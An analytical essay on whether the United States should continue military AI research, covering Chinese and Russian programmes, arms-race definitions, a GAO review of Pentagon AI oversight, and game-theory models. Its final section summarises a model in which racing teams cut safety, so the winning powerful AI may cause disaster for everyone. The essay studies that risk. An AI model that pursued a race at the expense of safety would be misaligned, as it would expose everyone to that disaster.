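In 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, the Chinese term for warfare shaped by AI. These documents show the leadership's ambitions but not the capabilities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

Purchases are better evidence. In 2021 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned arms companies had awarded in 2020, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A 2025 CSET study found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, many of them to private companies and universities. So China has a real and broad programme. But a contract proves only that a buyer agreed to pay for a system, and the most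 sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public notices.

Chinese officers have been less confident than American speeches suggest. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 64 articles that Chinese defence experts published between 2017 and 2022. The experts complained about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and systems they could not trust. Officers who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress shortfalls, and some of these problems may have eased since. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks the combat data that the United States, Russia and Ukraine have. Matheny told the Senate that the American military collects more relevant data than any other, although it does not make full use of it.

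There can be a wide gap between what an arms maker announces and what its product can do. In February 2025, the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle called the P60. Reuters reported that it used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour. The unveiling did not establish whether the vehicle can do this in mud, under fire, or while someone is jamming its sensors.

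Russia tested the Uran-9, a much-advertised robotic tank, in Syria in 2018. Russian military researchers later admitted that operators had repeatedly lost contact with it, once or twice for as long as an hour and a half. In built-up areas, they could control it only from a few hundred metres away. Russia's V2U, a small attack drone, got far less publicity. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart in 2025 and reported that it could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial Nvidia computer. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound dangerous, but the parts were real and Russia was using the drone at the front.

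The same scepticism should apply to American announcements. Flournoy wrote in 2023 that the Pentagon had promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years through its Replicator programme. By the August 2025 deadline, it had reportedly delivered hundreds.

All this shows that China and Russia are continuing, but the premise is that they will continue *whatever the United States does*. Their present behaviour cannot establish that, because the United States is continuing too.

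In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. This strongly supports the premise that rivals continue when one side stops, but it is only one case, and cheating was easy to hide. Even Amodei allows for an exception. He told ChinaTalk that both countries would keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger".

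The premise that rivals would continue even if the United States stopped is most convincing for weapons that are already useful in battle. Russia will not give up drones that resist jamming while it is using them in a war, and China would probably want them for a war over Taiwan even if the United States had none. The premise is less convincing for systems that frighten their owners as well as their enemies, such as software that could launch nuclear weapons. It could also be true even if American research makes rivals work faster than they otherwise would, which is the main claim of people who favour restraint.

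### Two mistakes about the Soviet Union

Governments have misjudged their rivals in both directions. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence officials predicted that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about five years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". Analysts used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. The true number was apparently four. The United States was ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

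US intelligence had earlier made the opposite mistake, underestimating Soviet progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The government had not yet told its analysts what its sampling aircraft had detected.

The missile gap shows that fear of a rival can lead a state to build far more than the rival's forces justify. The Soviet bomb shows that a state that relaxes because its rival seems years behind may have less time than it thinks. In both cases, better information would have helped more than a general rule to assume the worst or the best. Because satellites cannot count algorithms as they could missile launchers, estimates of Chinese military AI could be badly wrong for a long time before anyone noticed.

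### How long a lead lasts

Commercial AI spreads quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and let anyone download it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

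China has managed this with much less computing power. Anthropic cited an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres. If that is right, stricter export controls could lengthen the American lead, and the United States could lose that lead even without halting its research.

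As a rough calculation, a state that is seven months ahead and halts for six months while its rival continues at the same speed restarts one month ahead. If it halts for two years, it restarts 17 months behind. If copying then lets it progress 1.5 times as fast as its rival, it needs another 34 months to catch up. It would have to halt for 43 months to fall three years behind, as in Amodei's example.

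So the length of the halt matters a great deal, and Sankar's objection to six months was rhetorically strong but had less support from the calculation. The calculation has two weak points. A rival may keep its military results secret, which would slow copying. And if AI systems begin to do much of the research on their successors, the leader may speed up, so that each month of delay adds more to its lead than the last.

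Proponents cannot easily claim both that AI spreads too fast to stop and that a lost lead cannot be regained. Flournoy says that stopping is impossible because the mathematics is everywhere and the skills to build models have spread widely. In that case, a state that had fallen behind could find both the mathematics and the people. Lospinoso told senators that keeping models secret gives only "a time advantage", because the knowledge will get out.

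They can reply that software is the easy part, and the history of weapons supports them. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with the help of spies. The United States put its first stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, followed in 2017. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons have become harder to copy because so much of the knowledge lies in the experience of the organisations that build them.

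Cheap drones are at the other extreme. Russia first fired Iranian Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022, and within about a year it was making its own version in Tatarstan. It could do this because the aircraft was simple and it had the design and Iranian help. An AI-guided drone resembles a Shahed more than a stealth fighter, but a network that links satellites, drones and artillery across a theatre of war is closer to the fighter.

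Armed forces also have to learn how to use what they buy. Matheny recalled that in Project Maven, cleaning the data and getting networks to communicate were harder than the algorithms. Flournoy says the Pentagon is short of technical staff, computing infrastructure and flexible funding. A military that had stopped research for five years might copy a rival's model in months but still need years to train officers, connect its databases and find out where the software fails.

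This is the best case for the premise, but it supports something narrower than unrestricted research. A state could keep its engineers, data and test ranges and study autonomous weapons without fielding them. It would lose much less ground than a state that had dismissed its engineers.

Nobody can measure the "in time" part of the premise. A 17-month lag is harmless if no war comes, but could be disastrous if one breaks out in the tenth month. A rival that knew its advantage was temporary might even attack sooner because of it.

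### Spending and the arms-race label

Scharre denied in 2021 that there was an arms race, though the argument for continuing research is often described as a reason to win one. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, which may reach 20 or 25%.

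American spending on military AI was far below arms-race levels. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion for AI research and development in the 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's total. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most investment in it was private and unrelated to weapons. He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma.

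The Pentagon has since requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for 2026, the first time it has given them their own section of the budget. That was about 1.3% of a total defence request of just over $1 trillion. The category includes drones and other vehicles as well as software, so it is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's $5 billion. If it were, the growth would be about 18% a year before inflation.

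President Trump called for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, an increase of roughly 50%. Press reports in April 2026 said the administration had requested about $54 billion for one drone organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with most of the money dependent on a separate bill in Congress. Congress may not fund these requests, but no administration had asked for anything like this when Scharre was writing.

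Wallace's test concerns military spending as a whole, so fast growth in AI budgets does not by itself meet it. Budgets for any new technology grow quickly because they start small, and the Belfer Center's figures, which imply that AI budgets are growing by about a third a year worldwide, fit that pattern. The 2026 request for total American military spending was about 13% above the previous year, or around 10% after inflation, which is on the edge of Wallace's range, and the 2027 request is far above that range.

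China's official defence budget, however, has grown by only about 7% a year. The official figure omits some military spending, and outsiders disagree about how much, but its growth has not suddenly accelerated. Russia's budget has risen sharply because of the war in Ukraine. The American increase also pays for ships, missile defence and much else besides AI. The evidence of a race in Wallace's sense is therefore stronger than in 2021 for the United States, but still missing for China.

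Spending may be the wrong measure for AI. A battleship cost a visible share of a national budget, while an update that lets 10,000 existing drones pick their own targets might cost very little and alarm a neighbour just as much. Scharre allowed for a race that budgets would not reveal, an "arms race in speed" in which each side automates more because the other has.

In his "AI-first" memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one on drone swarms, and told officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. That period is shorter than any commercial lead measured so far, and it leaves little time for testing. The memorandum shows that American leaders are acting on their belief in a race, but it is not evidence that China is moving as fast.

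### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. He asked Project Agincourt, a team under Owen West, who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to design it. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up a component command.

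The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memo of 30 November that calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

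The command could be part of an arms race or ordinary modernisation, a distinction Scharre draws. Ukraine created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024 and Russia did so in 2025, so the United States is partly copying what two armies learned in battle. The command may matter more for its bureaucratic effects. Once a four-star officer, several component commands and new career paths depend on autonomous weapons, a later government will find it much harder to order a halt.

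Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. He meant that cheap new weapons can beat expensive old ones. As Vincent points out, France went on to win the war. It had 38 years to recover, and it used cannon to win the last major battle in 1453. The story supports the claim that a new weapon can give a large advantage, but it counts against the claim that the side that falls behind cannot catch up.

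West and Strasiser have at least promised to test the first of those claims. "Evidence will decide outcomes," they wrote in a letter of 19 October, which MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon is to use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. The letter gives no start date for the tests. If the Pentagon published the results, outsiders could compare AI-guided drones with hand-piloted and fibre-optic ones under the same conditions, instead of relying on manufacturers' figures.

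## Whether a better human-rights record justifies continuing

The fourth premise of the ceding-ground argument is that rivals with weaker human-rights records would make worse use of an advantage in military AI. Competitions and exercises may establish which side has the better drones, but they cannot test this premise. People who sell the technology often invoke it. An essay in Just Security cites Helsing, a German defence company that describes its mission as "artificial intelligence to serve our democracies", and David Ulevitch, an investor in such companies, who said that "democracy demands a sword".

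The premise combines the claims that the rival would use military AI to abuse people, that our having it would prevent the abuse, and that we would use it better ourselves. Each claim needs different evidence. Proof that China runs prison camps in Xinjiang does not establish how well the Pentagon tests its drones, or whether better drones would close the camps.

### What AI has contributed to abuses

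The best-documented case is Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression, according to Human Rights Watch's *China How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang* (2019). Police there use a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about people and flags those it rates as potentially threatening. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app officials use to communicate with the program and reverse-engineered it to find out which behaviours the program targets. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, says these include spending time abroad, having certain content on a phone, and using a lot of electricity.

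The platform apparently flagged the more than 2,000 detainees on a leaked list from Aksu prefecture, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020). Officials made the final decision, as they do with a machine-made target list. It is unclear how much of the platform is AI in the modern sense. A fixed rule could flag a household whose electricity use passes some limit, although the face recognition at Xinjiang's checkpoints depends on machine learning. Either way, the software let police search the lives of millions of people for reasons to suspect them, which they could hardly have done by hand.

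The platform belongs to the police, not the armed forces, though a company then owned by China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence contractor, developed the app. The Hudson Institute claims that under Chinese law any AI developed by private companies automatically belongs to the PLA. That is hard to believe, since the PLA buys AI from many private companies. The Chinese government has already used AI for repression in Xinjiang, which is strong evidence that it would do so again but much weaker evidence of how the PLA would treat foreign civilians in a war.

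Russia presents the reverse problem, because its attacks on civilians are military but AI has apparently played little part in most of them. In May 2025 the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson region amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The commission has since reached a similar conclusion about the bombardment of Ukraine's power system, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). A power station doesn't move, so a drone or missile needs only its coordinates to reach it.

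Ukrainian prosecutors say short-range drones have killed 287 civilians and injured 2,549 in the parts of Kherson region that Ukraine has retaken (Interfax-Ukraine, *Invaders increasingly use short-range drones against civilians, 127 killed in Kherson alone*). Drones have hit people at bus stops and in private cars, and have returned to the same spot after rescuers arrived. The prosecutors work for one side in the war, and their claim that cases across Ukraine are growing rapidly is hard to reconcile with their own figures, which average about 560 new cases a month in 2025 and 500 a month in early 2026. But the UN commission's chairman also reported rising civilian casualties from drones near the front (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, 2026, *The number of civilian casualties from long-range Russian attacks has increased*).

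The prosecutors say pilots carried out many of these attacks with first-person-view drones, which let them see the bus stop through a camera and steer into it. Keeping a human in the loop does not protect civilians when that human wants to kill them. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where software reportedly picked the exact target, is one of the few known cases involving AI.

AI could still make such attacks worse. Jammers protect some streets and ambulances by cutting the link between drone and pilot, but they would do much less against a drone that steers itself for the last 500 metres. Software could also let one pilot direct many drones. The claim that Russia would abuse military AI is therefore a reasonable forecast based on how its forces use simpler weapons, though people sometimes present it as a record of what AI has already done.

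### Deterring an invasion and stopping repression

The second claim is that an American or European arsenal would prevent the abuse. Even if the forecast is right, the history is discouraging for people who live under a repressive government. The United States had the world's strongest armed forces while China built the camps in Xinjiang, but it could not have closed the camps by force without starting a war with a nuclear power. Putting AI into American weapons would not have changed that.

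The United States could do no more for people in the Soviet Union when it alone had the atomic bomb, between 1945 and 1949. The number of prisoners in Soviet labour camps grew in those years, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing. The bomb may have helped protect Western Europe from invasion, but it did not protect people already under Soviet control.

Other measures affect repression more directly. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision, for their part in abuses in Xinjiang. A year later The New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips powered a computing centre used for surveillance in Urumqi, the regional capital. Tighter controls on those chips would have helped the people under surveillance more than American drones could.

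Deterrence protects human rights when a repressive state wants more territory. Russia has imposed its own system on the parts of Ukraine it occupies. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko report that military training there, including weapons handling, is now compulsory for children from the age of 14. Every town that Ukraine holds with the help of its drones is spared this. A Chinese conquest of Taiwan would put 23 million people under the government that runs the camps in Xinjiang, so a weapon that discouraged an invasion would do a great deal for human rights even if it changed nothing in Xinjiang itself.

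This supports the premise well, but it favours weapons that help a threatened state defend itself. It does not require the United States to lead in every kind of military AI. The best defence against an enemy's AI does not have to be AI either. Just Security suggests cutting the networks it depends on, fooling its cameras with camouflage, or using tactics absent from its training data. It cites Russia's jamming of Ukrainian drones, though AI guidance has since made that jamming less effective. A state's human-rights record has no bearing on which defence works best.

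### Whether other states copy the leader

A leading state might also prevent abuse indirectly, by setting standards that others adopt. In 2020 the US Department of Defense became the first military to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to *Responsible AI*, a page from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO). NATO adopted similar principles in 2021. So allies do follow, although perhaps because they have to fight alongside American forces. There is little sign that China or Russia changed course because of the American principles.

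China has influenced international technology standards without a military lead. The Hudson Institute cites documents leaked in 2019 from the UN's telecommunication union as evidence that China was shaping the rules for facial recognition. The union's standards are voluntary for its 193 member states, but governments without the staff to write their own often adopt them. China gained this influence by sending companies to the meetings with draft standards, which any democracy could do without building autonomous weapons.

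States may pay more attention to what a leading state does than to the principles it publishes. Just Security notes that the United States was the first to use drones extensively in war, and that others have since used them to commit atrocities or to watch and intimidate people, in more than one democracy. Drones would probably have spread anyway, so American practice may not have caused these abuses, but a leading state cannot count on others to copy only its restraint.

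The American standard has also changed. According to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy "clarified" that responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. An ally following the American lead would have adopted a set of ethical principles in 2020, but might now demand that its suppliers drop their restrictions.

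### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The same review is the best public test of the third claim, that we would use military AI better ourselves. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. It compared the projects with six "Responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things, but they are not binding. KJZZ reported that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they are only a memo, though one the department has signalled that people should follow.

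Officials on four of the ten projects said that their requirements, the formal list of what a system must do, were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. Seven officials expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know whether it would happen. Six officials had identified operational risks and four had not. The four may be more worrying, unless their projects were at an early stage, because a new military system with no risks would be very unusual.

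The ten did better on governance. All had taken at least one step to apply that tenet to their project, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But some practical obstacles were basic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the review, the Marine Corps complained that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

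The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help with such problems, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon reorganised it. By then the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, more than 120 for each person in the division. The armed services do much of the oversight themselves, so the ratio makes the shortage look worse than it is, but they rely on guidance that these three people are supposed to supply.

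Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that a council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks it set itself in 2022 to put the tenets into practice.

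In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official responsible for research and engineering. The people who check whether AI is safe to use therefore work for the person whose job is to develop new technology.

Independent testing has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees weapons testing to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. These figures cover weapons in general, but AI weapons need more testing than most because their behaviour is harder to predict.

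The GAO survey covered only ten projects. Even in a random sample, four failures out of ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and GAO warns that its sample cannot show how widely the findings apply. GAO asked its questions between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed, so the answers cannot reflect that change. The officials described their procedures, but nobody measured whether projects that followed the tenets harmed fewer civilians than projects that did not.

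The review shows that some of the safeguards meant to distinguish the United States from China have mostly not been put into practice. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. The review does not prove that the United States would use AI badly, much less that China would use it better.

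### Selling AI weapons to governments with poor records

Even a careful state may sell its weapons to a careless one. In August 2018 the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen bombed a school bus and killed dozens of children. Journalists traced the fragments to an American laser-guided bomb. The bomb's accuracy did not protect the children because someone had aimed it at the bus. Congress voted in 2019 to block further arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed the resolutions.

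A weapon that a democracy builds to stay ahead of a rival can even reach that rival through exports. In the 1990s Israel sold China the radar-hunting Harpy, which became one of the first autonomous weapons in Chinese service. China later displayed a drone that looks much like it.

Supporters of exports answer, with some justification, that a buyer who cannot get a weapon from a democracy will get one from China. Jordan turned to China for armed drones after the United States declined to sell it any. But it put them up for sale in 2019, apparently because it was dissatisfied with them, so the American refusal had still limited what Jordan could get. A supplier with the better product has some power to attach conditions.

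Conditions of sale are harder to enforce on software, because a buyer could load a new target profile without inspectors noticing. The seller could run the software on its own servers and switch it off after an abuse, but few armed forces would accept that, given that the Pentagon would not grant such a veto even to an American company.

### After an election or a coup

Weapons often outlast the governments that acquired them. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah of Iran. After the 1979 revolution, the Islamic Republic kept some of them flying for decades, though it struggled to get spare parts. A database, by contrast, is just as useful to a new owner. When the Taliban took Afghanistan in August 2021, they gained control of systems holding Afghans' fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, which foreign governments had helped to build. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022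 that the Taliban could use them to find opponents.

Two hypothetical states, Northland and Southland, have equally good drones, data and engineers, but Northland has independent courts and a free press, while Southland jails its critics. According to the human-rights premise, Northland should continue its research and Southland should stop, though Southland would ignore that advice. The government of a democracy like Northland can also change.

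Then Northland elects a party that fills the courts with loyalists and closes newspapers, while Southland's rulers fall and their successors hold free elections. Neither country's weapons have changed, but the premise now favours Southland and implies that Northland should stop. This time, though, Northland's government would ignore that advice. It has also inherited everything its predecessor built, and a coup would produce the same result faster.

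So the premise restrains only governments decent enough to act on it. It also depends on the character of the present government, which can change at the next election, while a weapon may stay in service for thirty years. Suppose each presidential election carries a 5% risk of producing a government that would seriously abuse military AI. Over seven elections, or 28 years, the chance of at least one such government is about 30%. If the risk per election is 1%, the chance is still about 7%. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, but anyone who justifies a long-lived weapon by the character of the present government is assuming that the risk is close to zero.

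Policy can change without a coup. The end of the Pentagon's civilian-mapping programme, the cuts to the testing office and the new meaning of "responsible AI" all followed an ordinary election. Surveillance of Americans is another example. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a contract partly because the law had not settled the limits on such surveillance.

Autonomy increases the danger of abuse at home, because rulers who want to use force against their own people normally need soldiers to obey them. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Armed drones that a few loyal technicians could operate would let rulers act without those soldiers. Before the election, Northland's voters might therefore ask which weapons they would want the other side to control if it won. Most should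 worry about a drone that finds people by their faces, though few would worry about a gun that shoots down missiles.

A government's record can also improve. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships until the late 1980s and are now democracies with good reasons to arm. And Northland cannot plan only for its own decline, because a halt would leave it exposed to Southland as Southland is today. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer weapons that would be hard to misuse at home, and to put limits into laws that a new government cannot cancel with a memo, rather than a general case against research.

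### The same argument in Beijing

China's government can also argue that its human-rights record justifies continuing military AI research. It regularly publishes reports on human-rights violations in the United States, and it could point out that China has not fought a major war since 1979, while the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and hit a school in Minab in 2026. It could conclude that American AI is the danger and that China must not fall behind. If each government believes that a better record justifies continuing and that its own record is better, both will continue.

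The United States and China can both use this argument without being equally right. Outsiders can compare how many people each state detains without trial, whether its courts rule against the government, and whether journalists can investigate the army. The United States does far better than China on these measures. However, they mostly describe how a state treats people at home, and armed forces mostly use weapons abroad. The domestic record is the relevant one for surveillance software, but conduct in past wars is a better guide for a targeting program, and that comparison is less favorable to the United States. China has fought few recent wars, though, so its record may only reflect fewer chances to kill foreign civilians.

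### Courts, the press and relative records

Defenders of the premise can reasonably answer the GAO review by pointing out that it exists, whereas nobody publicly audits the PLA. On 21 September, three Democratic senators wrote that they feared the Pentagon was putting adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to Military Times. Journalists uncovered much of what the public knows about Minab.

Courts are a weaker safeguard in war than this reply suggests. A judge did rule against Hegseth in Anthropic's California case, but Anthropic is an American company. American missiles destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, and its owners sued. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the decision to strike was a political question that judges could not review. Courts protect citizens and companies at home much better than people abroad who come under attack. Reporters can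 investigate those attacks, but usually only afterward, and the Pentagon can withhold its own findings, as it has done over Minab.

The more basic reply is that the premise only requires the United States to be better than its rival, and three filled posts out of ten may be better than none. This is correct, so the survey alone cannot refute the premise. But the comparison has to be between the safeguards each state will have when it uses the weapons, and the pressure to win a race weakens those safeguards. Just Security observes that democracy is slow by design, so the better state becomes a little more like its rival each time it skips a test or a debate to save time.

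A government that appeals to its human-rights record should therefore be willing to spend time and money upholding it. Congress could hold back part of the budget for autonomous weapons until the Pentagon fills the seven empty posts and restores independent testing. GAO has already asked Congress to consider a milder step, ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on who is responsible for AI and who is qualified to work on it.

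## The argument for restraint

Someone could accept that the United States would use military AI better than China or Russia and still want it to hold back. Supporters of restraint dispute the last premise of the ceding-ground argument, that continuing prevents more harm than it adds, for four separate reasons: one state's research drives another's, fast and fallible machines make conflicts more likely to escalate, replacing soldiers makes war politically easier, and letting machines kill is wrong whatever the result.

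These reasons call for different kinds of restraint. Rivals may react to research long before anyone fields a weapon, so an argument about their reactions applies even to laboratory research. Escalation depends mainly on which systems armed forces switch on and what they allow those systems to do. The moral objection covers only weapons that kill people, so it does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

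### How one state's research drives another's

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build missile defences around Moscow. The United States responded partly by putting several warheads on each missile so that some would get through, and the Soviet Union later did the same. Both countries ended up with thousands more warheads, and neither was safer.

Something similar may be happening with AI. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers followed American AI programmes closely and worried about falling behind. American officials cite Chinese plans in turn.

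Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, made the best-known objection to restraint in 1979, when he told Congress that the Soviet Union built weapons whether the United States built them or cut back. Russia's work on jamming-resistant drones, driven by the war in Ukraine, fits his description.

Supporters of restraint can reply that American research adds to the danger, even if it isn't the only cause of Russian or Chinese research, if it makes those rivals work faster, spend more or copy a discovery they would not have made for years. This reply is weak for weapons an army needs in a war it is already fighting, but stronger for systems a state would build mainly because its rival had them.

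### Two payoff tables

Game theory can make the disagreement more precise. Take Northland and Southland again, ignoring how each treats its citizens, and suppose each must choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to Northland and the second is its value to Southland.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race alone:

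| | Southland restrains | Southland races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Northland races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Southland holds back, Northland gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Southland races, Northland gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Northland therefore does better by racing, whatever Southland does, and Southland can reason the same way. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

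In a stag hunt, the outcome each state most prefers is that both show restraint. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

| | Southland restrains | Southland races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Northland races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Northland's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to Southland restraining. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* is above 2/3. At 50%, Northland should race, since racing is worth 2.5 and restraint 2, but at 80% it should restrain, since restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

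*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses both games to explain why states that want only security may still arm against each other, and when they might not. Cooperation is more likely when each side loses little if exploited, gains little by exploiting the other, and expects the other to cooperate. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. A state could get this effect by continuing research without fielding weapons.

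Jervis also argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A ship's anti-missile gun is easy to recognise as defensive, but a swarm of drones is harder to classify because the same aircraft can guard a coast or attack across a strait.

The dispute over military AI is partly about whether the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. People who fear ceding ground tend to think that a lead in AI would be worth more than mutual restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of restraint often think that even the leader would be safer if neither side had the weapons, as in the stag hunt. The answer probably differs from weapon to weapon. An army under fire would want to be the only one with drones that resist jamming, but it is much harder to see why a government would want to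 be the only one whose software could launch nuclear weapons without human approval.

Northland and Southland may also both prefer mutual restraint but race anyway, because each wrongly believes the other would take advantage of its restraint.

Restraint can be in each state's interest even in the prisoner's dilemma if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and then races every year after that. A state that races first gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 points in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which equals or exceeds the 1-point gain when *d* is at least a third. Most governments care about the future that much, at least in principle, but the calculation holds only if each state quickly notices when the other starts to race.

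### How teams trade safety for speed

The tables leave out the possibility that a state in a hurry will build something unsafe. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress equals its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

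A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At full enmity, when *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that skill varies between 0 and 1 and that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, each team's best safety level is 1/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Two teams at full enmity (*e* = 1) choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

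Information makes matters worse in this model. If everyone's skill is public, the leading team knows its lead, *L*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. The second team prefers this to losing if *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which holds when *s* is greater than *L*/*e*. The leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below *L*/*e* to stay ahead. With two teams at full enmity, the average lead is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing about skill levels.

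This result partly supports Amodei's claim that a comfortable lead makes caution possible, because a large enough lead allows full safety. But a lead of 0.1 at full enmity leaves a 90% chance of disaster. Reducing enmity would help the leader as much as extending its lead would.

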